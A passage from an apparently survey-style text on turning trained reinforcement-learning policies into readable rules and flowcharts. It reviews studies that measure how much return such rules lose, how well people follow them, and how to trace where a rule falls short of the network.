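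This game is small enough that Skirzyński and colleagues could use dynamic programming instead of training a network. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision and calculates the best action in every state. No rule can beat the resulting policy, so the true return gap is never negative. AI-Interpret works from recorded decisions and average returns, so it could also be applied to a trained network. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) applied a variant of it to people's clicks to describe how they plan without help.

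### From recorded decisions to a formula

AI-Interpret needs a vocabulary of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a possible action in a given state. For example, is this location still hidden? Is it at the end of a path? Has the highest possible number already turned up? The researchers write these questions in advance, and the flowchart can use no others. The algorithm then works as follows:

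1. Record the policy's decisions, and turn each one into a list of answers to the questions.
2. Group decisions with similar answers into clusters.
3. Search for a formula, up to a set size, that is true of the actions the policy took and false of the ones it passed over.
4. Run the formula as a policy and measure its average return.
5. If there is no such formula, or its return is too low, drop a cluster that is hard to describe and search again using the rest.

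Step 3 is a form of imitation learning. The formula is in disjunctive normal form, meaning that it consists of one or more lists of conditions, and an action is allowed if it meets every condition on at least one list.

The algorithm accepts a formula if

average return of the formula ÷ average return of the policy ≥ α

with α set to 0.7. This is the test in the paper's pseudocode. The main text subtracts a tolerance of 0.025, which lowers the threshold to 0.675. A formula can therefore pass after losing 30 per cent of the policy's return, or 32.5 per cent by the looser version.

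The ratio makes sense in this game because a player who never looks earns zero, but it would be misleading in a game whose scores start from an arbitrary number. For example, the best policy earns 9.33 points in the version where the numbers vary equally. If every player in that version received a 100-point bonus, a formula that lost 23 points per game before the bonus would still pass.

Dropping clusters keeps the formulas short, but on average they covered only 59 per cent of the recorded decisions. A formula still applies in the dropped situations, even though it was not fitted to them. The return test would detect a formula that performed very badly there, but not one that lost only a moderate amount of return. Anyone who wants to know what the flowchart leaves out could start with the dropped clusters.

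### Choosing among the allowed actions

A formula may allow several actions at once. To turn it into a policy, AI-Interpret chooses evenly among them:

probability of an allowed action = 1 ÷ (number of actions allowed in that state)

The rule "click a hidden location at the end of a path, unless a 48 has turned up" allows six clicks at the start, each with probability 1/6. After two clicks that don't reveal a 48, it allows four, each with probability 1/4. Once a 48 appears, it allows none, and the player stops.

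These probabilities mean that the formula does not distinguish between the allowed actions, whereas those in the two-door flowchart were the network's own frequencies. If the policy always began with the leftmost final location, the rule would match the policy's first click only one time in six but would get the same return. Choosing evenly can lower the return, however, when a formula allows one useful click and one useless one, because the rule will choose the useless one half the time.

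A program makes the flowchart by replacing each predicate with a plain-English question. The table compares the best policy with a computer following the flowchart exactly.

| Where the numbers vary most | Best policy | Flowchart | Return gap | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 0.80 | 2% |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 1.67 | 6% |
| Equally in all steps | 9.33 | 7.03 | 2.30 | 25% |

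The first two versions have an obvious place to look. In the third, the best next click depends more on what earlier clicks revealed, and a short formula captures less of that dependence.

### What people lose when they follow it

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts in four experiments. In three of them, one for each version of the game, people with a flowchart planned better and scored higher than people without one. The benefit was smaller when the strategy was more complex. In the other experiment, flowcharts helped more than training people with feedback on their performance. However, a flowchart stays on the screen, whereas people have to remember what they learned from feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which would help more once the flowchart was removed.

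The researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the method to see whether they mattered, and found that the imitation algorithm needed AI-Interpret's additions to produce readable rules.

A follow-up study lets us distinguish between the return lost by simplifying the policy and the return lost when people carry out the rule. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) gave 21 people the hardest of the three flowcharts, the one for numbers that vary equally. They gave another 21 people the same strategy as two sentences of instructions, written by hand, which told them to click one kind of location until they found a +10, then click another kind.

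The experiment made the rule as easy to apply as possible. Colours on the map showed which properties each location had, so nobody had to work out, for instance, whether a location was on the most promising path. The researchers didn't mention that the numbers were points, because they wanted people to follow the rule instead of inventing their own. Each person played ten rounds and lost 20 cents of a $2 bonus for every round with a wrong click or an early finish. The researchers then calculated what the clicks would have earned in the real game and compared this with the earnings of 60 people from the earlier study who had played the real game without help.

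| Who chooses the clicks | Clicks that fit the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | not reported | 9.33 |
| Computer following the flowchart | 100% | 7.03 |
| People with two sentences of instructions | 85.2% | 6.6 |
| People with the flowchart | 68.8% | 5.5 |
| People with no aid | 31% | 4.2 |

Simplifying the policy loses 2.3 points, and people following the flowchart lose about 1.5 more. Testing the flowchart only on a computer would therefore miss two fifths of the total loss. Even so, people with the flowchart scored 1.3 points more than people without it.

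People given the two sentences lost about 0.4 points relative to the computer. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent intervals are about ±1.2 for both groups, so this loss could easily be zero, but the flowchart group's loss is larger than chance would readily explain. The difference of 1.1 points between the two groups is less certain (*p* = 0.09, an effect of 0.41 standard deviations). There is stronger evidence that the sentences were easier to follow, since people using them made more correct clicks (*p* = 0.018) and took 21.0 seconds per round, against 31.6 with the flowchart.

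The comparison with unaided players is less direct because they were trying to score points, while the others were only following instructions. In practice, people might ignore a rule they dislike or misjudge whether a condition applies, but the colours and the cover story ruled out both in the study.

A short, correct rule can still be in the wrong form for the person using it. The flowchart is slow because its questions test whether a particular click is allowed, so the user has to think of a click, check it against the chart, and start again if the answer is no. With the instructions, the user can read what to click next.

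### Turning a flowchart into instructions

Becker and colleagues then wrote an algorithm, DNF2LTL, that produces such instructions automatically. It splits AI-Interpret's formula into lists of conditions and checks the policy's recorded games for the order in which the lists apply. Each list becomes a step. To decide when to move from one step to the next, the algorithm looks for a condition that is false throughout the first step and becomes true when the second begins. If several conditions qualify, it picks the one that makes the recorded games most probable. Finally, it deletes any condition whose removal makes the recorded games more probable, and translates the rest into English.

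For the version of the game where the last step matters most, the result is a single instruction to click hidden locations at the ends of the paths until you have seen them all or the latest one shows the highest possible number. The researchers could reuse it in other settings by changing a small dictionary, so that "click" becomes "look up" and "locations" becomes "hotels". They chose the wording after pilot tests of which phrases people followed most reliably, so the process was not fully automatic.

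In an experiment with 109 people, 55 received the instructions and were free to ignore them, while 54 worked without them. In one task, people planned a road trip that had to end in a city with an airport, and paid $10 each time they looked up a hotel price. Ordinary hotels cost between $30 and $45, so looking one up could save at most $15. Most airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, but one, chosen at random, cost only $20, so it was clearly worth looking for that one first.

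In the other task, people chose between three mortgages. One had an average interest rate of 0.5 per cent in the first year, 1.5 per cent for the next five and 2.5 per cent for the last 25. It looks cheap because the rate starts low, but the simple average rate over all 31 years is about 2.3 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the mortgage with a constant rate.

The instructions significantly improved people's performance in both tasks. This is better evidence of practical value than the results from the colour-coded game, because people had to understand the advice and choose to follow it. However, both tasks reward the same strategy of checking the most distant consequences first. The trial shows that people can apply this strategy to hotels and mortgages, but someone would first have to establish that it was right for a real borrower's mortgage.

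An aid can also cover only part of a policy. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used machine learning to find simple tips for people managing a virtual kitchen, and the tips improved their performance. The return gap is harder to define for a tip because the person has to supply the rest of the policy.

### Passing a strategy on without a flowchart

People can also learn a strategy by watching a machine use it and working out the rule. In an early experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people imitated a better but unintuitive solution found by an AI system, though later learners did not adopt it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 1,155 people, reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) and *Propagation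 and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026).

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links worth between −50 and 400. At first, players could see only the links leading out of their starting position, and each new position they reached revealed the links leading out of it. Avoiding losses earned at most 2,000 points, from ten moves worth 200 each. The best strategy was to take three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network with links worth 400, which could earn up to

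3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A small neural network learned this strategy in about five minutes of training. People rarely found it because they avoided the losses.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three first-generation players were trained neural networks. From the second generation on, each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, copied them, and tried each network themselves. They then played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these games. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which.

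Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines; nine of these populations kept it through the last generation and six lost it. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a population as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so many of the other players may not have been using it.

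The benefit also seemed to shrink as people passed the strategy on. In the generation that could learn directly from the machines, people scored 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations. Three generations later the advantage was 229 points, although the intervals around the two figures overlap.

Choosing whom to copy was important. 86.7 per cent of learners picked the highest scorer they could, and 90 per cent of those who could learn directly from a machine did so. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated the process and found that good strategies did not last if they were hard to teach or if learners could not tell which players were doing well. In the experiment, learners saw reliable scores, and the researchers had removed the 9 per cent of networks in which avoiding losses gave a higher score.

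Participants also wrote down how they played, but the next generation did not see these descriptions. After watching others play, 39.8 per cent of learners in the populations that began with machines described the strategy of accepting losses, compared with 1.9 per cent in the all-human populations. One learner, who had probably never seen a description of the trained network's behaviour, gave a compact rule for it, advising players to "Take a loss for the first three moves" and then go back and forth between two high-scoring points.

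The strategy had to be simple for this to work. In pilot studies, people could not learn or pass on strategies that needed a long, precise sequence of moves, but they found the easiest strategies without help from a machine.

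## How much return simple rules lose in published experiments

The Mouselab flowcharts lost between 2 and 25 per cent of the best policy's return even when followed without mistakes. Other researchers have measured the same kind of loss for rules that balance poles, land spacecraft, move simulated robots and play Atari games. Short rules often match the network's return on small physics problems but tend to lose more on robots and on games with many objects. The loss also depends on which features the rule can test.

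### Forty thousand rules

The largest study is the one in which Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 rules to trained networks. They took the networks from a public collection and copied them by imitation learning. Their 16 tasks fall into three groups:

- Eight classic control tasks, which are small physics problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 2 to 24 state variables.
- Four simulated robots from a physics simulator called MuJoCo, with 8 to 17 variables.
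- Four Atari games, with 20 variables in Pong and 452 in Breakout. The rules see a list of objects and their positions instead of the pixels on the screen.

The experiments used linear rules, decision trees and oblique trees, with very small neural networks for comparison. An oblique tree can test a combination of variables, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes.

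About 35,000 of the rules were for classic control, 5,000 for the robots and only 400 for Atari, so the hardest tasks have the least evidence.

On classic control, the rules almost always matched the networks. On the robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best method of fitting them. Small networks matched the original most often on classic control, and trees did so most often on Atari. Kohler and colleagues also found that the best combination of return and readability depended on the task. It was a tree in Pong and a small network in lunar lander. Some fairly readable rules solved Pong and the half-cheetah robot, but no rule solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 variables.

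In Pong, the least readable rules failed, while more readable ones succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a rule simple can help it generalise. Another possible explanation is that small networks are harder to fit than trees when the data are lists of object positions.

"Solved" here means reaching a fixed score, so a rule can solve a task and still earn less return than the network. The threshold for half-cheetah was 3,000 points, and a good network can score nearly three times that. For the Atari games, the threshold was the lower of the network's score and a human's.

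Results on Seaquest appear to conflict, but the difference may come from how the rules were tested. The earlier *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) fitted oblique trees with 64 nodes to networks for eight Atari games, including Seaquest. The trees matched or beat the networks in six games and came close in the other two. But the study compared the trees with the networks they copied, so a tree that accurately copied a network that played Seaquest badly would count as a success.

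The 2024 method also removed variables that never change, which cut Seaquest from 172 variables to 54. To fit oblique trees, the method tests the difference between every pair of variables, so the number of pairs fell from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, the fitting ran out of memory on the largest games.

### Measuring readability without readers

Testing 40,000 rules on people would be impossible, so Kohler and colleagues instead measured how long a computer took to choose one action with each rule, and the rule's size in bytes. The time stands in for working out a rule's next action and the size for reading the whole rule, a distinction made by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.

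A decision tree can be quick to use but slow to read. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but each decision needs only ten of them.

Timings also depend on the software. In the 2024 study, trees with 64 nodes took 236 microseconds per action when run through a standard library and 79 microseconds when rewritten as plain Python. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every rule in the 2025 study into sequential code without loops or array operations. Before unfolding, rules of the same form got almost the same readability score whatever their size, which contradicts studies in which people found larger models harder to understand. After unfolding, trees were faster than small networks, but a small network could use fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

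These measures agree with some broad findings about people, but they miss whether the quantities in a rule mean anything to the reader. A computer compares a ball's height with a threshold as quickly as it compares an unnamed number. The measures also can't show whether someone will find the rule easy to apply. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people followed a strategy more accurately from two sentences of instructions than from a flowchart.

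### Return lost, task by task

Kohler and colleagues show most of their returns in graphs, but three other studies give figures for individual tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees to networks for ten tasks. *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, whose key-and-door program appeared earlier, also converts networks for control tasks into ordered lists of if-then clauses. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, extracted sets of rules from networks that play Atari games from object positions.

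The trees in the table come from Ringer and Tokic, the clause lists from *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, and the rule sets from Grandien and colleagues.

| Task | Rule | Network's return | Rule's return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 500 | 488 | 12 |
| Cart-pole | List of 9 clauses | 489.8 | about 210 | about 280 |
| Cart-pole | List of 34 clauses | 489.8 | 473.3 | 16.5 |
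| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | −84 | −86 | 2 |
| Acrobot | List of 12 clauses | −84.3 | −87.2 | 2.9 |
| Mountain car | Tree, up to 340 leaves | −101 | −102 | 1 |
| Lunar lander, engines on or off | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 | −84 |
| Lunar lander, engines on or off | List of about 300 clauses | 221 | 155 | 66 |
| Lunar lander, adjustable thrust | Tree, 1,024 leaves | 262 | 236 | 26 |
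| Swimmer robot | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 355 | 355 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah robot | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 | 3,875 |
| Two-legged walker robot | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 | 2,102 |
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | List of 9 clauses | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.016 |
| Pong | Large rule set | 19.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Boxing | Large rule set | 93.0 | 91.2 | 1.8 |

The half-cheetah tree lost 44 per cent of the network's return but still met Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 3,000 for solving the task. The walker tree lost 54 per cent, and its returns varied more between episodes than the network's, with a standard deviation of 1,061 compared with 401, probably because it sometimes walked well and sometimes fell early.

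Results for half-cheetah differ widely between studies. The 2024 oblique trees matched their network, and the much larger tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted came within 5 per cent of its network. But Bastani and colleagues' network scored only 4,189, less than Ringer and Tokic's tree. A network that makes the cheetah run twice as fast may well need finer control and be harder to copy.

The negative gap for the lunar lander is surprising because the tree was fitted to copy the network's choices. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, learning quirks of its training that the simpler tree left out. If the network sampled its actions during the test, removing that randomness could also explain some of the gain.

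SYMPOL's results on control tasks suggest that some of the return a distilled tree loses comes from how it was fitted, and that a better tree of the same size could recover it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports a smaller difference between SYMPOL's trees and distilled ones in some grid mazes, which are simpler and less random. If a distilled tree loses a lot of return on a robot task, that is therefore weaker evidence against trees in general than the same loss in a maze.

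### Making the rule smaller

Ringer and Tokic started with large trees and cut them down step by step. They tried limiting the depth, removing questions where nearly all the recorded actions agree, and using their own method, DACP. DACP runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited nodes. It then runs the smaller tree to check the return and, if the return is too low, splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately.

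The check is necessary because a rarely visited node can be essential, like the critical states described earlier. With *R*₀ as the original tree's return, a smaller tree passes if it earns at least

min(max(previous return − Δ, floor), *R*₀ − Δ)

Here Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and the floor limits the total loss. Small losses can add up over successive steps until the return reaches the floor.

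DACP did best on most tasks, and typically the return held up until some point and then dropped sharply. The cart-pole tree could shrink to six leaves without losing return. For the lunar lander with adjustable thrust, the path was less orderly:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
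| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves averaged 68 points more than the one with 116, and just passed the threshold of 200 for solving the task. Returns varied a lot between episodes, but if each average came from 100 episodes, the difference would be too large to be due to chance. Pruning must have removed some harmful branches. Stopping at 116 leaves would have led to the wrong conclusion that a readable tree loses half the return.

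*From Black Box to Executable Logic* summarises a policy as a list of clauses. The method divides each variable's range into bins, and more bins give longer, more precise lists. With two bins per variable, the cart-pole list has nine clauses and mostly pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is tipping, which is the standard explanation of how to balance a pole. This list agrees with the network in about 90 per cent of states but loses more than half the return. With three bins per variable, the list has 34 clauses and recovers nearly all the return.

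On Acrobot, 12 clauses were enough to come within 3 points of the network's return. On the lunar lander, the return rose from −201 with about 20 clauses to 155 with about 300, still 66 points below the network's. Part of the loss came from the list format. On cart-pole, ordinary decision trees earned almost 80 points more than the lists, averaged over all the bin settings. Choosing the lists' cut points the way a tree would did not eliminate the difference.

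### What the rule can test

Grandien and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of features can matter. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on either a full list of relations between objects, such as distances and speeds, or a shorter list chosen by people who understood the game. The full list has many duplicates, such as the distance from the ball to the player and from the player to the ball. The table gives the returns when the positions of the objects were exact.

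| Game | Features | Hidden layers | Network | Rule set | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Full list | 1 | 17.0 | −15.8 | 32.8 |
| Pong | Full list | 2 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Pong | Short list | 1 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| Pong | Short list | 2 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Boxing | Full list | 1 | 97.0 | 77.4 | 19.6 |
| Boxing | Full list | 2 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 1.8 |
| Boxing | Short list | 1 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 1.4 |
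| Boxing | Short list | 2 | 78.8 | 67.2 | 11.6 |

In Pong, the network played well, but one of the rule sets scored 32.8 points lower, losing nearly nine tenths of the network's advantage over random play. The short list reduced the gap to 4.0 points. Each average comes from only five episodes, so the smaller gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 8 points, but the larger one is far too large to be chance.

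In Boxing, the short list of inputs reduced the networks' own scores. The return gap leaves out this loss because it only compares each network with its own rule set. The smallest gap in the table, 1.4, belongs to a rule set that scored 46, about half the best rule set's score. The effect was stronger when a vision system had to find the objects. One network then scored 38.4 and its rule set 38.2, so the gap was only 0.2 even though both scores were low.

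These rule sets are also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the sets contain many rules with long conditions, and that rules recommending different actions can apply at the same time.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* separates the effect of features from the effect of size. In one key-and-door task, a decision tree that tested relations between objects earned 0.968 with a median of 17 leaves. The same algorithm, given each object's column and row, earned 0.612 with 359 leaves. The clause count understates the length of the nine-clause list, because one of its conditions runs a shortest-path search. In the paper's other key-and-door task, a similar list relies on 133 lines of supporting code that the clause count omits.

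*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) handles raw Atari images by keeping part of the network. Image-processing layers reduce the screen to 16 numbers, and a decision tree tests those numbers to choose an action. The trees kept almost all the return in Ms. Pac-Man and between 98.9 and 102.7 per cent in Road Runner, excluding networks that always took the same action and were trivial to copy. But a typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 means. A neural network still handles the hardest part of the policy, turning an image into useful features.

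Qian and colleagues also tested rules that use linear regression to predict the action's number. This makes little sense when the numbers are arbitrary, because regression treats action 4 as halfway between actions 2 and 6, though it may be unrelated to either. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, these rules earned almost no return.

The same study has another case in which the rule with higher fidelity earned less return. For one lunar lander network, a tree chose the network's action in 78 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of its return. Logistic regression chose the network's action in 73 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of its return. The network was one of the weaker ones, so almost doubling its return is less impressive.

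### What predicts a large gap

Kohler and colleagues tested which properties of a task predict how readable its rules are. They trained a model to predict the two readability measures from facts about the task, then calculated how much each fact contributed:

| Property of the task | Share of importance for time per action | Share of importance for size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | 81% | 36% |
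| Length of the network's episodes | 11% | 9% |
| Network's margin over the solving threshold | 1% | 17% |

These figures measure how long the rules are and how slowly they run, and do not directly predict the return gap. Some of the relationship is arithmetic. A linear rule for Seaquest needs a weight for each pair of variable and action, so 180 variables and 18 actions require 3,240 weights, however well the rule plays. Evidence on the return gap has to come from comparing tasks.

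Rules seem to lose more return on tasks with more state variables. In Ringer and Tokic's study, the two robots whose rules lost about half the return have 17 variables each, and none of the other eight tasks has more than eight. Those two robots also have six joints to control at once, so the number of variables may not be the cause. Among the short clause lists, however, the one for cart-pole lost far more return than the one for Acrobot, although cart-pole has fewer variables.

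*From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves one reason why extra variables can hurt. Suppose the network switches actions along a slanted boundary, for example when the sum of several variables passes a threshold. A rule that tests one variable at a time has to approximate the slope with steps. With *B* bins per variable and *d* variables, the number of grid cells along the boundary grows as

*B*^(*d* − 1)

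With ten bins, that is on the order of 10 cells for two variables, 1,000 for four and 10 million for eight. A single oblique question that adds up the right variables could describe the same boundary. This fits the 2024 Atari results, where trees that test one variable at a time did much worse than oblique trees. The proof assumes that the policy visits all parts of the space evenly, but real policies visit only some of it, and the fitted lists were much shorter than this.

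Episode length matters mainly when mistakes build up. Small errors gradually unbalance a pole, but an Acrobot arm can usually recover from a swing in the wrong direction. The swimmer and the walker both have episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but the swimmer can't fall over, and its tree lost no return. Falling can't be the whole explanation, because the half-cheetah's episodes don't end early either and its tree still lost 44 per cent.

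Kohler and colleagues point out that a network scoring far above the solving threshold suggests an easy task. The wide margin lets the rule lose some return and still pass, but it also means there is more return to lose. In Ringer and Tokic's study, the half-cheetah network scored almost 6,000 points above the threshold, and its tree had the largest gap in points of any tree.

A network's sensitivity to noise may also predict how closely a tree can copy it. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained networks on cart-pole, mountain car and Acrobot. They saved each network when it first reached a target score, then again after at least 1,000 more episodes of training. Both versions met the target, but one usually coped better with noise added to its observations. The researchers fitted trees to both versions, with a linear formula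 at each leaf to estimate the value of an action. Trees fitted to the version that handled noise better usually played more like the network they copied. This makes sense if a tree's errors disturb a policy in much the same way as noise.

### Does readability have to cost return?

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that in one class of tasks it does not. Their mazes are grids with *k* box-shaped obstacles in *d* dimensions. The agent knows its position, moves one square at a time and pays 1 for each move until it reaches the goal. For every such maze, some oblique tree takes the shortest route from every starting point, and its depth grows no faster than

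log *k* + 2^*d*

In two dimensions, the proof works as follows:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle, and the row and column of the goal, into lines across the whole maze. The lines divide it into rectangles, and each rectangle is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Show that some shortest route always leaves a rectangle through one of its corners. The agent can therefore plan using only the corners.
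3. Calculate the shortest distance from every corner to the goal in advance.
4. Build a tree that first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the total distance through each of its four corners.

With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Each decision takes about 19 questions: about 16 to find the rectangle and three to choose the corner. But there can be around 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs a branch for each, so it is easy to use for a single decision but almost impossible to read as a whole. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues assume the tree is readable just because it is a tree. By the two measures described above, the tree would do well on time and badly on size.

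The theorem also applies if every move has the same fixed chance of failing, but it does not cover other kinds of randomness. The 2^*d* term makes it useful only for a few dimensions, since the term is 1,024 with ten. The theorem concerns the best policy for the maze, so a rule built this way would earn the same return as a perfect network, though it might take different routes.

Glanois and colleagues argue in a survey that finding a readable policy for a task with many variables resembles writing a program automatically from a specification. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Kohler and colleagues cite the survey and regard the failure of every rule on Seaquest as support for this view.

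The two arguments are compatible. Mansour and colleagues prove that good trees exist for their mazes and give an efficient way to build them. The hardness result concerns the worst case when searching for a rule, so a good short rule could exist for Seaquest even if no one has found it. Mansour and colleagues make the same point about Go, chess and protein folding. The result about slanted boundaries is stronger evidence of a real loss because it rules out any short and accurate rule of a particular form, though using a different form of question can remove the problem.

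Simple rules sometimes achieve a higher return than the network, as the power-grid tree did. Dmitruka and Freivalds also suggest that the tree did better because trees are naturally good at using on-off variables, such as whether a line is connected. They warn that longer training, or a network designed for grid-shaped data, could reverse the result.

For small control problems, there is good evidence that a readable rule need not lose much return. For robots and complex games, the published gaps are upper limits on the return a readable rule has to lose, since a better fitting method or better features might reduce them. None of the experiments in this section summarises a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning, which Qian and colleagues list as future work. Such an agent produces text from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so a researcher would first have to choose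 a short list of actions, such as which tool the agent uses next, and a set of features that people can check.

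## Finding out what the rule leaves out

Different omissions can produce the same return gap. A lunar lander rule that loses 66 points might ignore the craft's spin, fire the engine slightly too late, or fail only on the rare landings that begin with a hard sideways push. To find out which, the rule's author has to trace the lost return to particular situations and then work out what the network does differently in them.

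### Tracing the loss

One way to do this is to repeat five steps until the gap is small enough:

1. Run the rule for many episodes. At every step, record what the network would have done.
2. Work out how much return each of the rule's actions loses by the network's values (*V* − *Q*, as in the performance-difference lemma). Add up the losses for each leaf of the flowchart and rank the leaves by their totals.
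3. Build a hybrid policy, which uses the network in the top-ranked situations and the rule everywhere else. Run it and see how much return comes back.
4. Look for something that predicts the network's choices in those situations. Add a question about it to the rule and refit.
5. Run the new rule on fresh episodes.

The ranking uses total loss because counting disagreements can rank the wrong leaf first, just as it put the two rules in the wrong order in the row of 19 states.

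Many networks do not output action values. For these, if the simulator can restart from a saved state, the author can estimate the loss by running the network from that state many times, starting some runs with the rule's action and others with the network's own, and comparing the average returns. Action values, when available, may be badly wrong in states that were rare in training, so the hybrid policy is a useful check because it measures the return directly.

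A hybrid shows where the rule loses return but doesn't explain the network's behaviour in those states. Step 4 has to explain it, and needs a control because any new question makes the rule bigger, and a bigger rule may do better whatever the question is about. The author should therefore compare the new rule with one of the same size that uses only the old features.

### Handing states back to the network

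*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) builds hybrid policies from trained networks and a simple default, usually repeating the previous action. The default can also be a complete policy, so the decision rule could serve as the default.

They ranked the states with a method programmers use to find faulty lines of code. They ran many episodes in which the default replaced the network in randomly chosen states, and marked each episode as a success or a failure. A state ranked highly if episodes tended to succeed when the network acted there and fail when the default did. They then returned states to the network in order of rank until the hybrid policy reached 90 per cent of the network's return.

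| Task | States given back | Steps on which the network then acts | States given back if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 31% | 22% | 65% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 99% |

The figures for ranked states slightly overstate how well ranking works, because they take the best of four scoring formulas at each point. The share of states can also mislead, so a study should report the share of steps as well. In Demon Attack, the hybrid needs the network in only a fifth of the states, but those states make up 98 per cent of the steps, so the hybrid is almost the original network. In Krull, the hybrid uses the network in three quarters of the states, but only about a third of the steps. *Causal policy ranking* (2021), which uses random actions as the default, explains that this can happen because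 a ranking may favour states that matter a great deal but seldom occur.

In six of the 23 Atari games, the hybrid never reached 90 per cent. Pouget and colleagues had simplified the screen images to reduce the number of states, but play still reached many states that had not come up during the ranking, and the default acted in all of them. When they described the state in Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle, the network had to act on 41 per cent of steps instead of 54.

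Another of their results shows why the ranking should compare the network with the rule itself rather than with a generic default. They ranked the states for a good cart-pole policy and found that a poor policy chose the same action 80 per cent of the time in the top tenth. The two policies differed mostly in lower-ranked states. The poor policy had apparently learned the most important decisions first. A rule may likewise be right in the most critical states and lose return in the others.

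### Why the recovered shares may not add up

Suppose a rule for the factory gets everything backwards, replacing good machines and keeping worn ones. Starting with a good machine, it pays for a replacement in every period and earns −5.00, which is 10.34 less than the network. The author can hand back the good-machine state, the worn-machine state or both:

| States in which the network acts | Return | Return recovered | Share of the gap |
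|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine | 3.45 | 8.45 | 82% |
| Worn machine | −5.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Both | 5.34 | 10.34 | 100% |

The separate shares add up to only 82 per cent. Correcting the decision about worn machines recovers nothing by itself, because the rule never lets a machine wear out. Once the network makes the decisions about good machines, some of them wear out, and the same correction recovers the remaining 1.89 points. Ranking by lost advantage misses this too, since it covers only the states the rule visits. The rule's author therefore has to go back to step 1 after each repair.

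Shares can also add up to more than 100 per cent when two simplifications lower the score only in combination. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) simplified a network's memory and its input. In one test, either simplification alone left the score perfect, but the two together reduced it to 98 per cent. Undoing either one would recover the whole loss, so the shares would total 200 per cent.

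When a repair's contribution depends on the order of the repairs, an author can state the order used or average each contribution over every possible order. In the factory, the averages are 9.4 points for good machines and 0.9 for worn ones, which add up to the gap. This average, called the Shapley value, takes much more computation when there are many repairs, because each one doubles the number of combinations. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) restores states in groups, which leaves fewer combinations to test.

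### What might be missing

Once the author knows where the loss occurs, there are several things the rule might lack there.

| Missing structure | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| A variable | Change that variable alone and see whether the network's action changes. Then add it to the rule and refit. |
| Memory of earlier events | Compare the network's actions at moments that look the same but follow different events. Erase its memory and measure the return. |
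| A finely placed threshold | Keep the same variables, but move the cut points or allow more of them. |
| Deliberate randomisation | Make the network always take its most probable action and see whether its return falls, including against an opponent that adapts. |
| Rare critical states | Start episodes in those states, and hand only those states back to the network. |
| Planning ahead | Change something that will matter only many steps later and see whether the present action changes. Look for the plan inside the network and try to alter it. |

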